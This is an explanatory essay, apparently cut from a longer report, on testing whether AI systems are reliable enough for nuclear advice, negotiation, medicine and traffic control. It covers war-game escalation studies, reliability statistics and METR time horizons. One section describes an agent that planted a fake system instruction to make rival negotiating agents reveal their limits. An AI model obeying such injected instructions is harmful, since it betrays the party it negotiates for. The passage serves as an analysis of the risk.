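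The nuclear policy experts Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games show how models behave, not how a crisis between humans would go. They attribute the escalation to the texts models learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models have not learned from the private meetings where officials admit their doubts. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* (2026), suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

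Later research shows that results depend heavily on how the test is set up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on written scenarios, in which each model chose from a short list of actions that included no escalation. The study collected about 380,000 answers across four areas of nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in under 2% of answers.

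Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players making decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of it happening at least once in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

The rest probably comes from the games themselves, in which the models were trying to beat an opponent who was also escalating. Other studies also suggest that models' responses depend on how the task is framed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models in a game about Greenland escalated more after reading text that primed them for coercion, and that emphasizing law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to say directly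 whether a country should launch a nuclear strike but would choose a move in a game about the same decision. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models asked about a real war involving Iran considered a nuclear detonation highly unlikely, though they were forecasting what governments would do rather than making the choice themselves.

The objection that games lack real stakes is weaker for machines than for people. Stanislav Petrov knew in 1983 that he wasn't in an exercise. A language model receives both real and invented crises as text and may not be able to tell them apart. If it treats a real crisis as a game, a government needs to know how it behaves in games. A fair test of whether it is more dangerous than a person would have people play the same game, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a human comparison group.

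Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. Inconsistency may be the most worrying of these results when models are used as advisers, because an official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others.

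### Why diplomacy is hard to test

Very little public research tests AI on real diplomatic work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research published up to April 2026 and found 12 relevant papers. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy. The search relied mostly on titles and abstracts and couldn't include secret government tests, so the true number is probably higher.

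Performance in diplomacy is hard to test because the possible moves are unlimited and governments hide what they want. They also pursue several goals at once, so people disagree about what counts as success. A ceasefire that seems successful at first may collapse a year later, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

Pozniak and Sania therefore want to test AI as an assistant on narrower tasks, such as listing each side's interests or checking a draft agreement for missing obligations, and to return each result to an accountable person. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but good results on every separate task wouldn't show that a machine could run the whole negotiation, because much of the skill lies in deciding what to do next.

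### Making and keeping promises

Even a skilled machine would need the authority to make promises, and organisations can already give it some. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Suppliers accept this because the company takes responsibility for the contract. Organisations may also be held responsible for information their software gives. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about a discount from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

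In a siege, a machine could pass on the commander's promises as accurately as a person could. The police would have to stop it from making promises of its own, which is hard because even "you'll be fine" may sound like a promise to a frightened man. The man could not go to a tribunal if an officer shot him, so he would have to judge the police's promises by whether they had kept smaller ones, such as sending in food when they said they would. A machine could also build up this kind of record.

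Under treaty law, a person is expected to represent each state, so AI faces a legal barrier in diplomacy. Governments could change that rule, and they already review most agreements after their diplomats have negotiated them, so AI's lack of authority is not a permanent limit. People may still be reluctant to give it that authority. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control even though they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

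### Opponents who can rehearse

Anyone who negotiates with a machine can try to manipulate it. One agent in the MIT competition, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many opponents revealed their limits. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its opponents gave it some of the worst ratings in the competition. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites research finding that people can also exploit models simply by being persistent.

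Human negotiators also fall for tricks, but nobody can practise on an exact copy of the person they will face. If the police used a commercially available model, a kidnapper could try a thousand approaches on the same model at home and use the one that worked. A hostile government could do this on a much larger scale.

Developers can block particular tricks, and the police can limit the damage by withholding from the machine anything it mustn't reveal, such as where officers are. The police could also keep their model private so that nobody could rehearse against it. These measures would make manipulation harder, but probably never impossible, because a negotiator has to respond to what the other side says. A police force would therefore need to know how often manipulation succeeds against its machine, compared with its human negotiators under the same pressure.

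### "Are you a real person?"

The father may eventually ask whether he is talking to a human. He may stop trusting the machine if it says no, but if it says yes, the police have lied to him. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but it exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. A lie might therefore be legal in some cases, but if the father found out, he would have good reason to doubt everything else he had heard, including the promise that nobody would shoot.

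Research is mixed on whether telling people they are talking to an AI would make them less receptive. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written messages did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. In 2014, another team at the same university found that people who thought a computer was interviewing them were less afraid to open up and showed more sadness than those who thought a person was controlling it. The father might reject a machine, or he might find it easier to talk to because it can't be ashamed of him.

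Neither experiment involved an armed person, and attitudes may change as people get used to talking to machines. Being honest about using a machine may then no longer reduce trust, though the duty to be honest will remain. Until someone has measured the loss of trust in a realistic exercise, a police force that used such a machine would do best to say so at the start and have a human negotiator ready to take over.

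## How much testing it takes to show that a system is safe enough

A system may be safe even if no one can show that it is. Garmin's Autoland may be extremely reliable, but one emergency landing can't establish that. Regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough before it has been in service for the years needed to show it. They can work out how much testing they would need instead with simple arithmetic, but for the most dangerous work the amount is far more than anyone can do.

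### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of cases, and one case doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

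p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails no more than 1% of the time (3 divided by 300). One failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing without a failure would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the target isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years for each critical system, and each aircraft has many.

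For cars, Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances from American road statistics for 2013:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Showing a 20% improvement takes longer because the safer cars still crash, and testers have to tell two similar rates apart. A large improvement is much easier to show. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles of driving would give testers an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers.

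When Kalra and Paddock published these figures in 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's taxis have since driven 271 million miles, largely while in service, so most of the evidence came after the decision to release them.

Medical pilots are much smaller. In autumn 2026 Utah began a year-long trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. If doctors found no serious error in 500 cases, the error rate could be as high as 0.6%. Another 100 cases without one would lower that upper limit only to 0.5%. That rate may be good enough for acne cream, but an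 emergency line that took 500,000 calls a year would make 2,500 serious errors at the same rate.

### Why testing runs out

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure.

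Engineers had hoped to save time by running a program until it failed, fixing the bug, and extrapolating from the improvement after each fix. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix but on only 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight after 23 fixes. But the rarest bugs take longest to appear, and Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the 23rd would take more than 300,000 years.

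Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. As total testing time grew about 12-fold, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, that person would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

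Engineers can learn more from each test of a bridge than from each test of software. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40, so they can test it with a heavier load than traffic will ever put on it. Software often lacks this margin. An air-traffic planning program might handle 39 aircraft and 41, but fail on a particular arrangement of 40. Neural networks have a similar weakness, since a tiny change to an image can change what they recognise in it.

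This work does not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other engineers often cite it as if it did. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Testing can show that a system meets less demanding targets. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, safety software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to add separate protection. About 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support that failure rate.

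Aviation certification has relied on good development practice instead of a measured rate of software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Airliners' good record since then suggests that the practices work well. But they were developed for software that people wrote and could inspect, so the record is weaker support for applying them to a large neural network. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by statistical testing.

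### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply to the version tested, and developers keep changing their systems. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so the new version has to run for a long time before anyone can be confident in it. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it.

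Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 emergency calls a day and its developer replaces the model every 30 days. Each version handles at most 30,000 calls, so a perfect record alone can't show that the current version makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 calls, however many years the service has run.

Discarding all the old evidence is too strict if the developer has only corrected a street name. It is more reasonable after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change the network's answers to questions unrelated to the fault. The developer's record of past updates is also evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for a process about which nothing else is known. After n successes in n attempts, it gives the probability of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next update will be bad.

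A draft law Utah published in November 2026 would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they use, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Without such records, investigators may not be able to tell which version made a mistake.

### Simulation, near misses, prior beliefs and proof

Simulation can make the number of hours manageable. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but the tests are only as good as the simulator and the method for recognising a wrong answer. If the simulator leaves out one fatal hazard that occurs once every 10 million hours, the true failure rate will be at least 100 times the aviation target, even if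 the system never fails in simulation.

Testers can also count near misses, which are more common than accidents. Hawk's seven errors in 90 minutes of simulated air traffic revealed a weakness even though no aircraft came too close to another. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to an accident, measuring the rate of near misses takes roughly a thousandth of the testing needed to measure the rate of accidents. But that ratio comes from human operators and may not apply to a machine. A driverless car that never follows too closely could still drive at full speed into an obstacle it doesn't recognise.

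Another approach uses Bayesian statistics to combine the test with earlier knowledge, so that a prior belief works rather like extra test data. Someone might start with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in a million hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, their expected failure rate would fall from 1 in 1,000,000 hours to 1 in 1,001,000. Nearly all their confidence would come from the prior belief. That is reasonable if the belief is based on long service by an almost identical system, but for a new kind of AI it may be little more than opinion.

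Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case at once. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* says this is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application for which proof could give practically complete assurance. Since then, Australian researchers have completed a computer-checked proof, in 2009, that a small operating system kernel called seL4 behaves as its specification requires. But a proof relies on written descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and either can be wrong. Proof is useful in runtime assurance, where engineers apply it to a simple monitor instead of the whole AI.

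### Three programs and a vote

Redundancy seems to offer an easier way to reach extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli describe three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. Each program is wrong once in a million runs and runs once a second, so on its own it would fail about every 12 days. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is:

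3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At 3,600 runs an hour, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. But some inputs may be hard for every team. If 1% of each program's failures occur on inputs that defeat all three, the vote will fail at 1% of a single program's rate, or about once every three years. The table shows how quickly such shared failures spoil the benefit:

| Share of each program's failures that all three have in common | Average time between failures of the vote |
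|---|---|
| None | 10,600 years |
| 0.1% | 32 years |
| 1% | 3 years |
| 10% | 4 months |
| All | 12 days |

Showing that programs fail independently is as hard as showing that the whole system is reliable. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it happen. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions brings some improvement over using one.

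Using one language model to check another has the same weakness, because developers train most models on much of the same public text. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A check that works differently, such as a radar measurement of the distance between two aircraft, is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

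### Releasing a system in stages

Because some doubt will remain after any test, Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use. A staged release limits how many people a faulty system can harm while developers collect evidence. Expanding too quickly is risky because, by the rule of three, a system that has handled 500 cases without a serious error could still make 30 in the next 5,000 (5,000 × 0.006).

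The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 500 reviews count as 250, and the bound doubles to 1.2%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, claims a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans, according to Deseret News (2026). Neither figure measures safety directly, because the disagreements could be anything from differences of taste to dangerous mistakes. At 96% agreement, doctors would disagree with about 20 prescriptions in 500.

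Reviewers usually check a smaller share of cases as a pilot grows. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, 10,000 renewals would contain about ten, and the sample would include only about one of them.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot and complained that the state had not consulted the board. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that incidents in the pilot had ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". These reports are reassuring about common errors, but a small pilot would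 probably not reveal a rare and dangerous one.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, cited a warning by medical scholars that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Similarly, Utah's draft law does not count checking a sample of decisions, or checking a decision after it has reached the patient, as meaningful review. A doctor who examines every prescription the next day still learns as much about the error rate as one who approves each in advance, but may be too late to protect the patient.

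The state does keep some control over the experiment. Its contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to approve changes to the safety protocol in writing, so the company can't relax the checks on its own.

### Which human benchmark is fair?

Human operators never had to pass tests like these. An American airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying for a full licence. Even if the pilot had no accidents in those hours, the rule of three would show only that the pilot has at most one accident every 500 hours, which would be a terrible record for an airline.

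Licensing can work with so little evidence because examiners already know a lot about people. For pilots, they have a century of records. Pilots get tired, misread instruments and fixate on one problem, so airlines limit their hours and give them a colleague who can notice mistakes. Examiners know much less about how a new AI system will fail, and they can't assume that a system that handles difficult cases will also handle easy ones. But if copies of a program are identical, each hour that one of them runs is evidence about all the others.

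The aviation target of one failure per billion hours applies to equipment, not to pilots. By ALPA's figures, jets flown by pilots had one accident for every 629,000 successful flights, a record that reflects both pilots and equipment. Showing that an automated system matches it would take about 1.9 million flights without an accident. A thousand aircraft making five flights a day could complete these in just over a year. But if pilots stayed on board and corrected the system's mistakes, the flights would not show that it could replace them. Removing the crew would also make some equipment failures more dangerous, because regulators allow more frequent failures when a crew can manage them.

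Human performance also changes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A machine that outperforms past human operators may therefore still do worse than people using current equipment.

The fairest benchmark is the service people would otherwise get in the same kinds of cases from the whole team with its current tools. For someone calling an understaffed emergency line, that might be 20 minutes on hold, so even a moderately reliable system could help. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where human error is common and a robot might treat patients whom surgeons can't. Two well-trained controllers with software that warns of conflicts set a much higher standard, so comparing a machine with a single average controller would be too lenient.

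### Sieges and earthquakes

Negotiation and large rescues are the hardest work to test. Suppose human negotiators end 95% of sieges without a death. To show that a machine fails no more than 5% of the time, testers would need to see it get through about 60 sieges without a death. A police force with ten suitable sieges a year would need six years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times before then. A machine exactly as good as the human negotiators would have less than a 5% chance of passing. To detect an improvement from 95% to 97%, researchers would need about 1,500 sieges handled by humans and another 1,500 handled by the machine.

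Even if enough sieges took place, they would differ too much to treat as repeats of the same test. A machine's success with suicidal fathers would be weak evidence of how it would handle a kidnapper who wanted a ransom. The cause of each outcome is also difficult to identify. A man might surrender because of something the negotiator said, or because he was exhausted. If he died, the commander's decision to send in officers might have mattered more than the conversation. Engineers can often reconstruct a car crash and run the software through it again, but nobody can repeat a siege to find out whether saying something different would have saved someone.

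A large rescue seems to provide more data, since one earthquake may involve 1,000 decisions about whom to treat first. But the same blocked roads, failed phone network and faulty software can affect all of them. If the correlation between errors in any two decisions is 0.1, those 1,000 decisions contain about as much information as ten independent ones:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

Ten trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of up to 26%. Rescue services can add exercises, which help find faults but include only the problems their planners thought of. They can also test a system thousands of times on smaller skills, such as recognising severe bleeding in a photograph. Nobody yet knows how well scores on these tests predict how many people would survive an earthquake.

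## Whether more data and larger models remove the limits

How much testing a system needs depends on how often it fails, and developers have been lowering that rate quickly by training larger models on more data. If the trend continues, this year's failures may be a poor reason to keep human operators. But a system's average score can rise a lot while its behaviour stays erratic, so it matters which failures are disappearing.

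### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how reliable language-model agents are from how often they succeed. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, consults a database, and changes bookings or pays refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

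Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent how confident it was after it finished, and used another language model to look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking who the customer was. This gave them twelve measures:

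| Dimension | What the measures capture | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same | Little |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request | Already high for tools and formats; modest gains for wording |
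| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Clear gains in the match; mixed results in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | Far fewer broken rules in the newest models |

The researchers measured consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging the results over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first agent's managers can learn which tasks it fails and exclude them from its operating domain.

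Overall reliability rose only slightly in two years, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. No model was very consistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

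The results varied even though the researchers had turned off random word choice in every model that allowed it. Rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change a word, and in a long task one different word may lead to a different plan. Turning off randomness therefore does less to answer Cummings's complaint about varying results than it first appears to.

The agents coped well with broken tools, but some failed when given the same request in different words. That would matter less in air traffic control, where pilots use standard phrases, than on an emergency line, where callers use their own words.

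This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence about operators' work. Both benchmarks consist of office tasks, and the team tried only one set of supporting software with each. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Switching off randomness may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which have stronger successors.

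A model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so some people think that reliability needs no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at the limit, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The objection is slightly stronger than this reply suggests, because an agent with accuracy a must have a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Very high accuracy would therefore make models consistent, but they could still mishandle reworded requests that the test left out, and their failures in the remaining 1% of cases could still do harm.

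The team also argues that the more independently a system acts, the higher the standard it should meet. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but nobody should leave it in charge.

### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

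chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. Then 1/β is about 1.16, and the same curve gives the other values:

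| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 75 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 19 seconds |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only the 50% and 80% horizons, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

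The extrapolation is unstable in practice. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes. On that curve the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. The model had failed a few tasks that should have been very easy, so METR also fitted the curve as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which would put the 99% horizon near four minutes. A handful of failures on easy tasks can therefore change the 99% horizon more than tenfold. Such failures get in the way of estimating the longest task a model can do, but they may be the most important results in the data for judging whether it can do an operator's job.

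Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Giving a model a shorter task within that range would therefore improve its reliability much less than METR's curve predicts.

The 50% horizon is still rising fast. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR (2026) calculated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

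METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured whether the 99% horizon does. If a 99% horizon of five minutes also doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass an hour in about 13 months, or in about 25 months at the older rate.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its earlier set that were supposed to take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

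Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

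A time horizon measures the difficulty of a single task, not the length of shift an AI could work unattended. Many of an air traffic controller's tasks take seconds, but the controller has to get nearly all of them right. The relevant part of METR's curve therefore covers short tasks at very high success rates, where there is the least evidence.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. GPT-5, with a horizon of just over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Managers could exclude the tasks it always failed if they could recognise them. The tasks with mixed results are riskier, because one successful trial would make them look safe.

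### A thousand decisions in a row

Small error rates add up over a shift. If a system gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used a similar calculation to argue that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. This argument wrongly assumes that every error is final. If the system notices and corrects 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, which has the same effect as making a tenth as many, the chance of a shift without a harmful error rises to 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it corrects 99% of them, the chance is 99%.

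Agents that finish week-long software projects must already be correcting many of their mistakes. If each project takes 1,000 steps and an agent completes half of the projects, it leaves a fatal error uncorrected only about once in 1,400 steps on average. Mistakes are easy to correct in software because an agent can run its program, see it fail and try again.

More data and larger models may help a system detect its mistakes sooner, but how long it has to correct them depends on the work. Most errors in planning traffic flows can wait for minutes or hours, while operators get fewer second chances. Hawk had time to correct its one unsafe instruction in the August exam, but a rescuer who pulls out the wrong beam can't put it back, and a negotiator who insults a man can't make him forget it by apologising.

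Real mistakes also aren't independent. Suppose the system still makes one error per 1,000 decisions on average, but the errors come in bursts of ten. About 90% of shifts now pass without an error, which looks like a large improvement, but in the others the supervisor faces ten errors at once. One mistake can also cause the next, as when language models playing air traffic controllers said "Roger" because they had said it before.

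### What scale has improved

The best evidence that scale helps with physical control comes from driving. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported using about 500,000 hours of driving data to train models to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's path. The models' errors fell along a power law as training computing power increased, meaning that each tenfold increase removed the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 20%, halving the error would take about 1,300 times as much computing. Larger models also drove better in simulation. The improvement is dependable but becomes expensive. It is also an average over all the driving in the data, so it mostly reflects ordinary traffic.

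Progress on unfamiliar problems has been more dramatic. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. This is strong evidence that AI can cope with some situations nobody has described to it. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, so performance also depends heavily on the software around a model. But players of these games can explore by making mistakes, which an operator often can't do.

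Results from real work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

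Monitoring a training run is the closest of these tasks to an operator's job, since it means watching a long process and noticing when something goes wrong. A success rate of 79% is useful when failure only wastes computing time, but it would be far too low for a reactor control room. OpenAI's figures are also for whole tasks, not single decisions, and a person might have failed some of those tasks too.

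In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the leading models on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's measure, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which is about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizon from a different index of AI ability, and researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Even if the estimate were ten times too large, benchmark horizons would still be a bad guide to how reliable AI is at work.

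Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar conclusion when it gave six models some of its own staff's tasks. None of them met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Part of the gap comes from how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, where models have improved fastest. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

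Larger scale will probably help control more than negotiation. A simulator can show within minutes whether two aircraft came too close, so a developer can give a model millions of practice shifts. A siege has an outcome too, but nobody can simulate a desperate man well enough to score every sentence a negotiator says to him, and a model that practised on a simulated one might learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. Rescue lies in between, because a computer can score a drone's search for hidden people more easily than a decision about whom to treat first.

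### Rare events

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that rare events could limit this progress. Developers usually drive until the car meets a situation they didn't expect, fix the problem and resume driving. How well this works depends on how many kinds of unexpected situations there are.

Suppose a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are only ten kinds of surprise, all equally common, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will almost certainly meet every kind, and its engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the fleet will meet about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing those will remove only 0.1% of the danger, because each was so unlikely to happen again. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very rare events together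 account for much of the total.

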